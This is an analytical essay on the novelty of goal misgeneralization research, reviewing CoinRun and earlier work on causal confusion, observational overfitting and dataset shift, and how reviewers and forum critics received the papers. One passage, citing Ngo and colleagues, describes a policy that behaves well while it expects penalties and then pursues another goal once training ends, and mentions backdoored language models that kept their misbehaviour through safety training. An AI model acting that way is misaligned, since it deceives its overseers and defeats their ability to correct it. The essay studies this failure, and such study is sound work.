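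In some cases, the word "goal" adds very little. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a user called Alice. It scores each flight using three weights, for cost, stops and flying at night. Alice prefers cheap daytime flights but strongly dislikes stops, and her true weights are $(-1, -5, -3)$. In both training examples, she picks the only nonstop flight, which leaves at night and isn't the cheapest. The weights $(1, -5, 2)$ explain these choices equally well, so the assistant may learn that she likes expensive night flights and book the worst option for her next trip. Since the goal here is the set of weights, saying that the assistant learned the wrong goal describes the same ordinary statistical problem as saying that the data didn't determine the weights.

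The same is largely true of image classifiers. Shah and colleagues reinterpret an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, had snow around them. The classifier then labeled any photograph with snow "wolf". Shah and colleagues would say it had the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, but saying that it relied on a spurious correlation with snow leads to the same predictions about new photographs. For this and the three other image examples, they list the same capability, "image feature detection", which is so broad that it hardly separates competent failures from incompetent ones.

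The CoinRun agent is different because describing its goal leads to new predictions. "Reach the wall" and "keep moving right" both fit its behavior on ordinary test levels, where they lead to the same error. They imply different behavior when the agent can pass through the wall, and Langosco and colleagues used this difference to decide between them. Whether an agent lacks skill or has the wrong goal also affects what engineers should do next. More practice at jumping could help the agent that falls into the pit reach the coin, but it would only help the other agent reach the wall more reliably. Engineers can't tell from the scores which kind of agent they have, because both score zero.

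## Earlier experiments on causal confusion and RL generalization

Low scores also can't show whether anyone had produced goal misgeneralization before May 2021. In many earlier experiments, agents earned little reward in new conditions. An experiment counts against the claim to the "first empirical demonstrations" only if it shows that an agent kept its skills and used them to pursue a different goal.

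Shah and colleagues set three requirements for their own examples, which also work well as a test for older ones. The model must behave well in training and badly in deployment. It must still show clear capabilities in deployment. Its behavior there must also be nearly optimal for some non-trivial task, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it.

### Imitators that copied the last action

Causal confusion seems to be the earlier problem most similar to the CoinRun failure. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied behavioral cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. They open with a hypothetical example of two self-driving networks, one given images of the road and dashboard and the other given the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver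 brakes, so the network given the unmasked images learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the expert's braking well but drives badly, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

They then produced the same problem in five simple tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a hopping robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Experts trained with reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. The imitator's input included the previous action in the "confounded" condition but not in the "original" condition. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Both conditions used the same network designs and demonstrations.

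All the imitators reached near-zero error on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. When they had to choose the actions themselves, the imitators that weren't shown the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action played worse than the one that didn't, even though it predicted the expert's moves better.

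The previous action is misleading because it predicts the expert's current action so well. In MountainCar, they shared 0.654 bits of information. The two variables that caused the expert's action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with it, so picking the inputs with the strongest correlations would have kept the previous action and dropped a true cause.

De Haan and colleagues had planted the misleading input themselves, so they also reproduced results from a driving simulator in which Wang and colleagues had given some imitators the car's recent path:

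| Imitator's input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The extra information again improved prediction and made the driving worse, although the collision counts vary a lot. De Haan and colleagues trace the same symptom back to a 2006 paper on off-road driving, which did not explain it causally. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later treated copying the previous action as a widespread problem in its own right, and tested a remedy in settings where nobody had deliberately added the misleading input.

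It is hard to say that these imitators had a goal. The rule "do whatever you did a moment ago" predicts the hypothetical car's behavior as well as a desire to drive on without stopping does, and it is simpler. The ICML definition supports this reading. Its test is whether a lookup table from current observations to actions explains the behavior better than a goal does, and in the confounded condition the observation includes the last action. In the games, a table that maps each observation to the number on the screen would completely describe a pure copier, so the copier's low reward would count as a failure of capability.

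DeepMind's definition gives a less clear answer, because it asks whether the system could quickly learn to do the task properly. De Haan and colleagues' remedy suggests that something close to this was possible:

1. Draw a random list $G$ of zeros and ones, one for each input variable, and hide every variable that has a zero. Train a single network to predict the expert's action for all such lists.
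2. Run the network in the environment with different lists and record the total reward for each.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts reward from $G$, use it to choose which lists to try next, and finally keep the most promising one.

The 30 variables they used for Pong allow over a billion possible lists, so the third step needs a model of the rewards. In MountainCar and Hopper, the procedure found the correct causes after tens of episodes. The network already contained a good policy and only had to ignore the misleading input, so it arguably meets the capability condition. But "repeat the last action" is nearly a trivial task, and de Haan and colleagues never ask whether a failed imitator was incompetent or was competently doing something else.

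Their remedy works because an imitator meets new conditions as soon as it takes over from the expert, so letting it act exposes the bad policy. Consistent with this, de Haan and colleagues found that causal confusion wasn't a problem for generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the imitator acts in the environment throughout training. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, also acted for itself throughout training, and that didn't help. If someone ran the three-step procedure on the original CoinRun levels, a policy that saw only the coin and one that saw only the end wall could both earn full reward, and the procedure would provide no basis for choosing between them.

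### The timer in Sonic

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) is closer to CoinRun because its agents learned from reward. Its opening example is the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with 47 levels for training and 11 new levels for testing. The agent earned reward for moving right. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced it most highlighted the timer and scoreboard, along with clouds and other background objects that scroll past as the character advances.

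Song and colleagues checked this by training an agent that could see only the scoreboard. It still reached a training reward of 5,000. Then they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, which raised the reward on the new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so the effect, though modest, is probably real.

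These agents had learned the wrong cue but not a wrong goal. A fixed level unfolds in the same way each time, so the clock can tell a player when to jump. On a new level the timing is wrong, and the player runs into things. The agent has no rival objective, since moving right was the actual reward. (In CoinRun, moving right was only a proxy for it.)

Song and colleagues also built a mathematical version in which one can see exactly what goes wrong. Suppose the best action is a linear function of the underlying state, $a = Ps$. The agent doesn't see $s$ directly. It sees two scrambled copies, $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$. The first scrambling is the same in every level, while the second is random and belongs to level $\theta$. Both matrices satisfy $W^\top W = I$, so either copy is enough to recover the state. An agent that trains on one level can then rely on any mixture of the two:

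$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps \quad \text{for every } \alpha$$

All these policies are perfect in training, which is underspecification again. In a new level $\theta'$, the action becomes

$$a = \alpha P s + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$$

and only $\alpha = 1$ still gives the right answer. For any other value, part of the agent's control signal responds to a garbled state. In a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent can't remove the bad component.

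As in CoinRun, two rules work equally well in training but not later. The outcome is different because the agent here uses the misleading feature to identify its state, and acts erratically when it gets that wrong, whereas in CoinRun the misleading feature was a place to go. Song and colleagues connect their work to spurious correlations and invariant risk minimization, but they measure only the gap between training and test reward and don't distinguish agents that act incompetently from agents that skilfully do something else.

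### Reward errors and model errors

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) applied to reinforcement learning the causal methods that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen had developed for statistics. In a block MDP, several environments share the same hidden states, dynamics and reward, and differ only in what the agent observes. For example, a dishwashing robot should behave the same way after the kitchen wallpaper changes. By comparing environments, the method tries to find the variables that matter and discard the rest.

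Their first theorem is that an agent has to keep the variables that enter the reward directly and everything that influences those variables, however indirectly, because it has to predict future reward as well. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but the agent also needs to know how fast both are changing.

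A later theorem comes surprisingly close to separating goals from capabilities. Suppose an agent learns a simplified model of its environment. Let $J_R$ be the largest error in the model's rewards and $J_D$ the largest error in its predictions of what happens next. For a policy whose smoothness constant is $L$, with future rewards discounted by $\gamma$ per step, the true value $Q$ of an action and the value $\bar{Q}$ that the model assigns to it satisfy

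$$|Q - \bar{Q}| \leq \frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1 - \gamma}$$

Langosco and colleagues later suggested that goals correspond to an agent's understanding of the reward, and capabilities to its understanding of the environment. If so, $J_R$ is the goal error and $J_D$ the capability error. Zhang and colleagues add the two together because they want to limit the total loss, whatever its source. A large gap in value could therefore come from either kind of failure.

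Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments to show that agents generalize better with their method than with standard training, not to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. They report improvements over both single-task and multi-task baselines. Moving the coin in CoinRun wouldn't fit their setting neatly either, because it changes where the agent has to go as well as how the level looks. They do warn that some training environments may contain spurious correlations that disappear later and cause "catastrophic failures in generalization". They cite Song and colleagues for this, so by 2020 researchers in this area were already building on one another's examples.

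### CoinRun before the coin moved

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They placed the coin at the far right of every level. Touching an obstacle kills the agent, and each level lasts at most 1,000 time steps. They wanted a game simple enough that a sufficiently trained agent would play every level almost perfectly.

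The correlation behind the best-known case of goal misgeneralization was part of the game's original design. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent on this default version, it learned to reach the end of the level. Agents that other researchers had trained to play well since 2018 probably learned the same thing, although this would depend on their networks and training methods. Nobody would have noticed, because the test levels also had the coin at the end.

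In the standard test levels the coin is always at the end, so any failure there is a failure of capability. The agent died, got stuck or ran out of time. Song and colleagues trained a range of image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new levels, which means they failed on roughly 35% to 75% of the new levels. Zhang and colleagues cite the CoinRun paper and other work from 2018 for the finding that standard methods need many thousands of environments to generalize.

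Researchers on generalization may have paid so little attention to wrong goals because their agents mostly couldn't cope with unfamiliar levels well enough to pursue a wrong goal there. The 2021 preprint on objective robustness lists varied training as a condition for the failure, and its agent trained on 100,000 levels, a thousand times as many as in Song and colleagues' comparison. With that much practice, the agent could cope with unfamiliar levels, so researchers could see what it was trying to do there.

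The Procgen benchmark, which Cobbe and colleagues published in 2020, extended this approach to more games. Its training and test levels also came from a single distribution, so it couldn't measure generalization under distribution shift either.

Kirk and colleagues released their survey of generalization in deep reinforcement learning in November 2021, between the preprint and the ICML paper. They describe the field's benchmarks and methods in common terms and argue that procedurally generating levels is not by itself a good way to design benchmarks. CoinRun illustrates the point, since 100,000 generated levels can all have the coin in the same place.

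The survey also makes it a little harder to attribute the gaps in the ICML paper's reference list to distance between fields. One of the survey's co-authors, Amy Zhang, was first author of the block MDP paper and had also worked with Krueger on risk extrapolation. Kirk commented on drafts of the ICML paper. The ICML paper still doesn't cite the block MDP paper.

### The earlier work side by side

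The last column of this table covers the June 2021 preprint, version 4 of the ICML paper and version 2 of DeepMind's paper.

| Earlier work | Did the agent stay competent? | Can one attribute a wrong goal to it? | Did the authors separate the two failures? | Which of the three papers cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Haan and colleagues, control tasks and games | Mostly not, once it was in control | Barely: repeating an action is closer to a habit | No | None |
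| Wang and colleagues, simulated driving | Partly: it drove, but less far and with more collisions | Barely, for the same reason | Not in the results de Haan and colleagues reproduce | None |
| Song and colleagues, Sonic | Partly | No: it relied on a wrong cue | No | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, block MDPs | The aim was to keep it competent | No: the reward is the same everywhere | Reward and model errors appear separately, but only their sum matters | None |
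| *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* | Yes, given enough levels | Probably, but the tests couldn't reveal it | No | DeepMind |
| Cobbe and colleagues, Procgen | Yes, given enough levels | Possibly, but the tests couldn't reveal it | No | ICML and DeepMind |

The "Song et al." in DeepMind's reference list is a different paper, about the algorithm Shah and colleagues used to train their CoinRun agents.

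De Haan and colleagues' paper is the most serious omission. Its central result is that a policy can predict an expert almost perfectly and still fail because it relies on the wrong feature, which is the imitation-learning version of what happened in CoinRun. The paper would also have given Langosco and colleagues a useful contrast, because causal confusion goes away, at least in simple tasks, when the learner can act and see the consequences, while goal misgeneralization can persist however long the agent practices in the training environment.

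### How far the claim holds

In deep reinforcement learning, the claim holds up well against this earlier work. None of these experiments shows an agent that learned from a correct reward, kept its skills in new conditions and visibly used them to pursue a different goal. The qualifier "explicit", which appears in only some versions of the claim, matters less than one might expect. The CoinRun and Procgen agents probably had the wrong goal, but no one had shown it, because that required moving the coin.

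The restriction to reinforcement learning matters much more. Version 7 of the ICML paper drops it from the related-work section, where the claim conflicts with DeepMind's interpretation of older image classifiers. In 2018, Narla and colleagues reported that their skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. The same year, Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia classifier gave more positive diagnoses for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Shah and colleagues interpret these as systems with the goals of detecting rulers and detecting hospitals. If that is right, both classifiers demonstrated goal misgeneralization more than two years before the preprint, and the wolf-and-husky classifier of 2016 did so even earlier.

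That reading is doubtful, for the same reasons that classifiers are a poor fit for the concept in general. But version 7's claim depends on that reading being wrong, and it didn't need to. Version 4's wording, roughly "the first demonstrations in deep RL", is more accurate and easier to defend.

The 2021 preprint is a smaller achievement than "first" may suggest. By 2020, other researchers had built the game it used, shown that policies rely on features that only correlate with success, described how several policies can perform equally well in training, and proposed causal remedies. The preprint added a test in which a competent agent would behave differently from an incompetent one, and measurements of where the agent went as well as its score.

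A comparison of half a dozen papers can't prove that nobody did this earlier. A counterexample would need a correct reward, a proxy that diverged from it in the test, and a record of behavior detailed enough to show the agent pursuing the proxy. That record is probably the hardest to find, because papers on generalization usually report average reward. Some older experiment may well have produced a skilful agent with the wrong goal, with only its low average reward published.

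## How reviewers and critics framed the novelty question

The papers' reviewers were among the people most likely to know of an older experiment of that kind, if one exists, but almost nothing they wrote about the papers is public.

### The review record

ICML kept its reviews private in 2022, and its pages for the poster and spotlight talk by Langosco and colleagues give no scores or comments. Most papers accepted that year got a spotlight talk, so theirs isn't a sign of special enthusiasm. The pages also don't show whether another conference rejected the paper in the year between the first preprint and its acceptance.

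The poster page lists eight keywords. The first is "DL: Robustness" (DL means deep learning), and others cover safety, deep reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning. Three are catch-all headings ending in "Everything Else", which suggests that the subject didn't fit the conference's categories very well. None mentions transfer learning, domain adaptation or causality. Authors normally pick the keywords when they submit, and conferences use them to find reviewers, so the paper may well have gone to specialists in reinforcement learning rather than to statisticians who work on covariate shift. This is only a guess, and the keywords don't show what the reviewers thought of the paper.

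DeepMind's paper, by Shah and colleagues, has even less of a review record. The bibliography DBLP lists it only as a preprint. The first page of its second version has the line "Preprint. Under review", but a widely used conference template printed that line on any preprint, so it doesn't prove the paper was under review. No review of it seems to be public, so the broadest claim in either paper, that a classifier's spurious correlations can count as goal misgeneralization, has no known response from a referee.

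Some later papers that use the term did pass peer review. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR normally publishes reviews on OpenReview, but the conference's own page for this paper has only the abstract.

In the published ICLR text, Ngo and colleagues include a note for "this reviewed manuscript" explaining that they mainly contribute conceptual analysis of existing findings rather than new empirical or theoretical ones. That sentence is missing from the corresponding passage of a version they posted online. It reads like a reply to a reviewer who had asked what was new, though they may simply have wanted to explain what a position paper is.

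The other two papers appeared at reinforcement learning venues. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) called goal misgeneralization "relatively new" and said that few works had focused on it. It appeared at a workshop on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to pursue whichever goal someone specifies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the Reinforcement Learning Conference. Krueger, a co-author of the ICML paper, co-wrote both. Reviewers in the field were thus willing to accept the term, but they may not have thought the failure was new, since a paper about an old problem under a new name can also be worth publishing.

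### The first readers

The public discussion took place mostly on forums for alignment researchers. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the experiments there on 23 June 2021 (jbkjr is Jack Koch's username). Koch and Langosco hoped to convince the wider machine-learning community, "especially those who study OOD robustness", that the problem exists. They added that it might already seem obvious to many forum readers.

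The comments support the second half of that expectation. Of the five, one is a moderator's note and the other four are favorable. Neel Nanda liked how clearly the videos showed an agent doing something foolish and suggested turning them into short clips. Shah was glad that the experiments had "finally been run". Nobody mentions dataset shift, covariate shift or causal confusion, or asks whether an earlier experiment had shown the same thing.

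"Finally" sums up what these readers thought was new. Shah, who had advised the project, also put it among the highlights of his *Alignment Newsletter*, where he referred readers who didn't know the topic to articles on objective robustness, inner alignment and mesa-optimization, all terms from alignment research. That literature already contained the idea but not the evidence. Shah didn't compare the work with statistics or with earlier research on generalization.

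In the same issue, he discussed two framings of the problem from Koch and Langosco's companion post on terminology. The objective-focused framing assumes that sufficiently capable models will be mesa-optimizers. The generalization-focused framing is about how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions, whatever happens inside it. Under the second framing, designers have to get the right behavior on the training distribution and make sure that the model never behaves catastrophically on any input.

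Shah strongly preferred the generalization-focused framing, but noted that his preference wasn't independent support for it, because the description came partly from his own talks and comments. His choice matters for the novelty question because the second of those two problems is recognizably a robustness problem. It resembles the worst-case formulation that the 2021 preprint borrowed from the OOD literature, but the standard of success is different. Most dataset-shift theory limits the average error in a new setting, while success in Shah's framing means no disaster anywhere, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

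Oregon State University's *Alignment Reading Group* also scheduled a discussion of the preprint. It invited anyone interested in the reliability and safety of current reinforcement learning systems, but this too was a group for people interested in alignment.

### Two technical comments from 2021

Jacob Hilton, who had helped the team with interpretability tools, left the comment closest to what a specialist in dataset shift might have written. He was commenting on a check described in the forum post. Koch and Langosco took a CoinRun agent that other researchers had already trained, published and analyzed, and put it in levels where the coin had been moved. This agent also ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, unless it ran into the coin by accident.

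That result bears directly on the claim to be first, because it confirms that one agent in other people's published work had already learned the wrong goal. The wrong goal was also easy to miss, since the earlier, close analysis of the agent's network had found that it seemed to assign value to the coin.

Hilton had no doubt that the agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". But he pointed out that the published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks some gray squares in the corner of the screen. The agent therefore faced changes in both the coin's position and the game's appearance. The behavioral result still holds, since the agent played competently despite both changes, but the team's analysis of the network is weaker. It had found that the features for detecting coins became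 muddled in the new levels, which either change could have caused.

Hilton also considered why the team's tools gave the coin less credit in the new levels. The early layers of the network might respond less to the coin, or the later layers might give less weight to what the early layers detected. He thought the cause was probably a mixture of the two. Although he didn't put it this way, the first explanation means the agent fails to perceive the coin, and the second means it fails to value it. If both happen in the network at once, the agent's behavior can still be clearly goal-directed, but its failure can't be neatly classified as one of capability or one of goal.

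In the other long comment, a reader with the username adamShimi asked why capability failures became more common, and objective failures rarer, as the team randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels. He guessed that the agent had learned that it should do something more complicated than run right, but wasn't yet good enough to do it. That seems plausible, because an agent that goes after coins on awkward ledges has more chances to die or get stuck than one that heads for the wall. If so, part of the improvement in the agent's objective led to extra capability failures, and the fall in objective failures overstates how much more reward the agent earned.

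None of the five comments is a reply from the authors, so these questions went unanswered on the page.

### Only a failure of generalization

*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post in which DeepMind's researchers discussed their October 2022 paper, met with more skepticism. One commenter thought the examples looked like failures of capability, not alignment. The commenter made the dataset-shift objection in everyday language, arguing that in one example the environment suddenly changes and the agent has no means of adapting, "So of course it fails."

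Both papers agree with critics that goal misgeneralization is a kind of out-of-distribution failure. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey called it "a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure" in 2021, and the abstract of "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (ICML 2022) has the same phrase. The remaining dispute is whether this wider category is enough to understand what went wrong.

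DeepMind's researchers tested two changes on the same agent, which followed a companion between colored spheres. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with an "anti-expert", a companion that visits the spheres in the wrong order, it moved around capably but in that wrong order. The agent hadn't trained for either change, so the objection "of course it fails" applies equally to both. But it doesn't predict that the agent would do nothing useful in one case and accumulate a large negative reward in the other.

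A skeptic could answer that one doesn't need goals to predict this. Anyone who knew that the agent had learned to copy its companion would expect a misleading companion to mislead it and a flipped image to confuse it. That is true, so the comparison supports only the modest conclusion that one has to know what the agent relies on, as well as that the data changed. It doesn't settle whether what the agent relies on should be called a goal.

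The same commenter was unimpressed by Tree Gridworld, where the agent keeps learning while it chops down the forest. This looked like a success to the commenter, because the agent made one mistake and then recovered. The DeepMind researchers had anticipated this objection in the post. The agent recovers only because the trees eventually grow back. If the environment were changed slightly so that extinct trees never returned, the agent would never recover, even if it learned from its mistake. The researchers also argued that continual learning doesn't remove the problem in general, because whenever a system acts, everything it has experienced so far can serve as its training data and the present situation as the test.

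Another exchange was about how common the failure is. A reader concluded that systems can misgeneralize while staying surprisingly competent, but only in odd circumstances and not by default. A co-author agreed about present systems but disagreed about future ones, which he expected to be more general and more competent. The paper's examples can't confirm this prediction. If it is right, the older literature's focus on incompetent failure reflected the systems researchers had at the time, and competent failure should make up a growing share of failures.

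By 2025, some researchers treated the two problems as parts of one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that safe generalization requires a policy to act capably in new situations and to use its capabilities for the designer's intended goal. On that view, "it is only a failure of generalization" correctly classifies the problem but is no longer an objection.

#### Proxies that hold everywhere

If goal misgeneralization is a failure of generalization, the obvious, long-standing remedy is to train in more varied conditions. Ngo and colleagues agree that this would remove many of the spurious correlations behind it, but they think some would remain. Their example is the goal of acquiring resources, which training on a wide range of tasks could keep reinforcing because many real tasks require a policy to obtain money, tools or information first.

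Ngo and colleagues list the link between resources and success under spurious correlations, but the label doesn't quite fit. Grass doesn't make an animal a cow, so a model trained on photographs from enough places will see that link break. But resources help an agent succeed in one environment after another, so a method that keeps only stable relations would keep this one. The keys-and-chests game is a small version of the same problem. An agent needs a key to open a chest in every level, in training and in the test, and the only change was how many keys it could use. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests.

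This is a better reply to the dataset-shift objection than the appeal to severity, because the proxy is causally useful and invariance-based methods aren't designed to remove proxies of that kind. But the reply has limits, because a designer who suspected the problem could include levels with surplus keys. An agent that wasted time on them would then lose reward if time was short. As with the coin, the difficulty is thinking of the right variation in advance.

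#### Very small shifts

Ngo and colleagues also describe a case in which a tiny change in the data leads to a large change in behavior. A policy that understood its own situation might behave well while it expected penalties, then pursue another goal once it detected that training was over. They cite experiments by other researchers in which language models that were deliberately trained to misbehave after a certain date often kept that behavior through later safety training.

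To test whether a model can notice such differences, they asked GPT-4 whether various news articles could have been in its training data. It classified all of them correctly. Even without explicit dates, it used indirect clues, such as a person having changed jobs since its training. They caution that this tests only whether the model recognizes material from after its initial training on text, not whether it can tell the later stages of training from deployment.

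Ben-David and colleagues' framework for dataset shift covers cases where behavior changes greatly after a small change of input. If a learning method could produce two classifiers that give the same answers before a certain date and opposite answers after it, the distance between the documents from before and after that date is the largest possible, however similar they look to a person. The bound then permits an error rate of 1, as it does in CoinRun, so the theory gives designers no protection against this kind of failure.

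### Whether the goal does any work

Other critics accept that some failures are competent but question what is gained by attributing goals to the agent. Hilton, despite detailed technical reservations, found the attribution natural in CoinRun, but it is less clear in other cases.

In the keys-and-chests game, jbkjr and Langosco described the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In his comment, adamShimi proposed another reading, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". The two descriptions lead to much the same behavior on ordinary levels, but once the agent has every key, only the second gives it a strong reason to go straight to the remaining chests.

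The game described in the forum post shows collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them instead of opening the last chests. This fits a liking for keys well, and adamShimi called it "quite funny, and yet perfectly fitting". But the agent also mistook the display for objects in the maze, so the behavior is evidence of both a wrong goal and incompetence. As adamShimi realized, the informative cases are those in which the agent doesn't get stuck this way, and he asked what it did then.

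A commenter on the 2022 post found it awkward to attribute goals to language models at all. Replying to another reader, one author partly agreed. He wrote that language models still look competent in some respects in strange circumstances, but that the team "had trouble attributing any simple goal to them". This concession matters because the paper's definition requires behavior that is consistent with some other goal. If a system is competent at many things but no simple goal fits its behavior, the definition either doesn't apply or needs a goal so complicated that it merely restates what the system did.

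#### The case of InstructGPT

In the same post, the DeepMind researchers discuss at length InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model would still explain how best to rob a grocery store. This may be an example of specification gaming, with the fault in the ratings, rather than of a system competently doing what its training should have discouraged. The raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims, so they might have rated such an answer highly.

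The researchers asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that ratings for answers like this would have varied a lot between raters. The researchers therefore proposed asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model's actual answer is goal misgeneralization, and if not, it is specification gaming. They expected such questions to get harder as systems grow more complicated.

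Later writers weren't always as careful. The online text of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* presents InstructGPT as a speculative example that DeepMind's researchers attributed to goal misgeneralization "(rather than reward misspecification)". In their post, the researchers had left open which of the two explanations was right. The ICLR version omits the words in brackets.

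This ambiguity is about the boundary with specification gaming and is separate from the one about dataset shift. Resolving it requires knowing what the training signal would have been for an answer the model never gave. Dataset-shift research usually takes the right output for each input as given, so it has no standard way to handle cases where the people providing those outputs disagree.

#### Agents with several goals

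Dorn and colleagues studied the same question experimentally by training agents in a simple environment with several possible goals, only some of which they could specify to the agent. They found that agents generally pursued a mixture of goals and that the choice among them was often "inexplicable". They suggested that this choice results from implicit goal conditioning, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues each time.

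If that is right, "the agent has learned the wrong goal" is too simple. An agent that heads for one object when the room has a certain shape, and for another when it doesn't, has learned a link between a feature of its surroundings and its behavior. Researchers on shortcut learning would describe it in almost the same way. An observer can still use the goal to predict what the agent will do once it has set off, such as taking a detour around an obstacle. But the observer would use the feature to predict where the agent will head, which matters most for safety.

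The result also complicates the ICML paper's formal definition. An agent like the one Dorn and colleagues describe could pass the definition's test on every path, but with a different reward function each time. It would always count as goal-directed, even though no single goal would predict its next choice. The definition is therefore compatible with their findings but leaves out what is most puzzling about them.

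Dorn and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization "often stems from underspecification", so researchers who work on it accept the older account of its cause. They ask why an agent settles on one of the available goals, which the older account was never meant to explain.

### A new name for old work

The commenters on these two posts didn't complain that a new name was hiding older work, though a statistician might have. Any argument for that complaint has to be based on what the discussion left out.

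That case is reasonably good. The reception of the 2021 preprint fits Moreno-Torres and colleagues' warning about inconsistent names. Readers placed the preprint in a line of work that began with mesa-optimizers in 2019. Someone who discovered the topic through the newsletter and followed its links would have found more alignment posts, but nothing that led to de Haan and colleagues' experiments on causal confusion, which were about as old as the theory of mesa-optimizers and included actual failures.

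The name and its presentation do, however, point towards the older field. The researchers who adopted the name in 2022 did so partly because the word "generalization" emphasizes that link. Both abstracts mention out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness in the first sentence, and the poster's first keyword is robustness. A researcher on OOD generalization who searched for recent papers would have had a fair chance of finding this one. The names "objective robustness failure" and especially "mesa-optimization" would have made that less likely.

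A new name also does less harm when it marks a useful difference. "Covariate shift" and "label shift" are both kinds of dataset shift, and nobody thinks the names hide that, because each kind calls for a different correction. The same standard can apply to goal misgeneralization, which deserves a name if the usual response to failures under shift can backfire when the goal is wrong, but the term adds little beyond emphasis if engineers should respond as they would to any other such failure.

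### When a better world model makes things worse

Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned models, a dynamics model $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ of how the world responds to actions and a reward model $p(r_t \mid s_t)$. They argue that if the reward model is systematically biased, improving the dynamics model "could actually increase goal misgeneralization".

They offer no experiment or proof, so it is worth working out when the argument holds. Suppose a policy already pursues the wrong goal, and let $c$ be the probability that it gets where it is heading. Let $V_{\text{wrong}}$ be the true reward if it arrives and $V_{\text{fail}}$ the true reward if it gets lost or stuck. Its expected true reward is then

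$$J(c) = c\,V_{\text{wrong}} + (1-c)\,V_{\text{fail}}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dc} = V_{\text{wrong}} - V_{\text{fail}}$$

A better dynamics model raises $c$. Goal misgeneralization then happens more often, as Ngo and colleagues say. The true reward falls only if arriving at the wrong goal is worse than getting lost. The examples in the two original papers differ on this:

| Example | If the agent lacks skill | If it skilfully pursues the wrong goal | Does skill lower the true reward? |
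|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | It dies or gets stuck, usually without reward | It reaches the end and sometimes hits the coin by accident | No |
| Keys and chests | It would open few chests | It opens chests but wastes time on keys | No |
| Colored spheres | Standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 | It follows the anti-expert into a large negative reward | Yes |
| Tree Gridworld | Most of the forest survives | It clears the forest and its reward collapses | Yes, until the trees grow back |

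CoinRun, the best-known example, supports only half of the argument, because better platforming skills wouldn't get the agent to go for the coin but wouldn't do any damage either. Tree Gridworld is the closest match, because there the agent's own improvement causes the collapse. The comparison is loose in one respect, since the CoinRun agent learned no separate dynamics model that engineers could improve without changing anything else.

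Improving the dynamics model can also change which goal a policy pursues. Suppose an agent's reward model correctly assigns the coin a value of 10 but assigns the end wall 12, when the wall is really worth nothing. The dynamics model correctly predicts that the agent can reach the coin, but wrongly predicts that an enemy will stop it half the time on the way to the wall. The agent compares 10 for the coin with $0.5 \times 12 = 6$ for the wall and collects the coin. Engineers then fix the dynamics model so that it correctly predicts that the agent can always get past the enemy, which raises the agent's estimate for the wall to 12. The agent now runs to the wall, and its true reward drops from 10 to zero because the dynamics error no longer offsets the reward error.

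This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which adds reward errors and dynamics errors to set an upper limit on how wrong the agent's estimates can be. In the example, fixing the dynamics lowers that limit but leaves the agent worse off. The estimate for the wall is off by 6 before the repair and by 12 after it. Both errors are within the limit, which is at least 12 each time because it has to allow for the reward model's error of 12.

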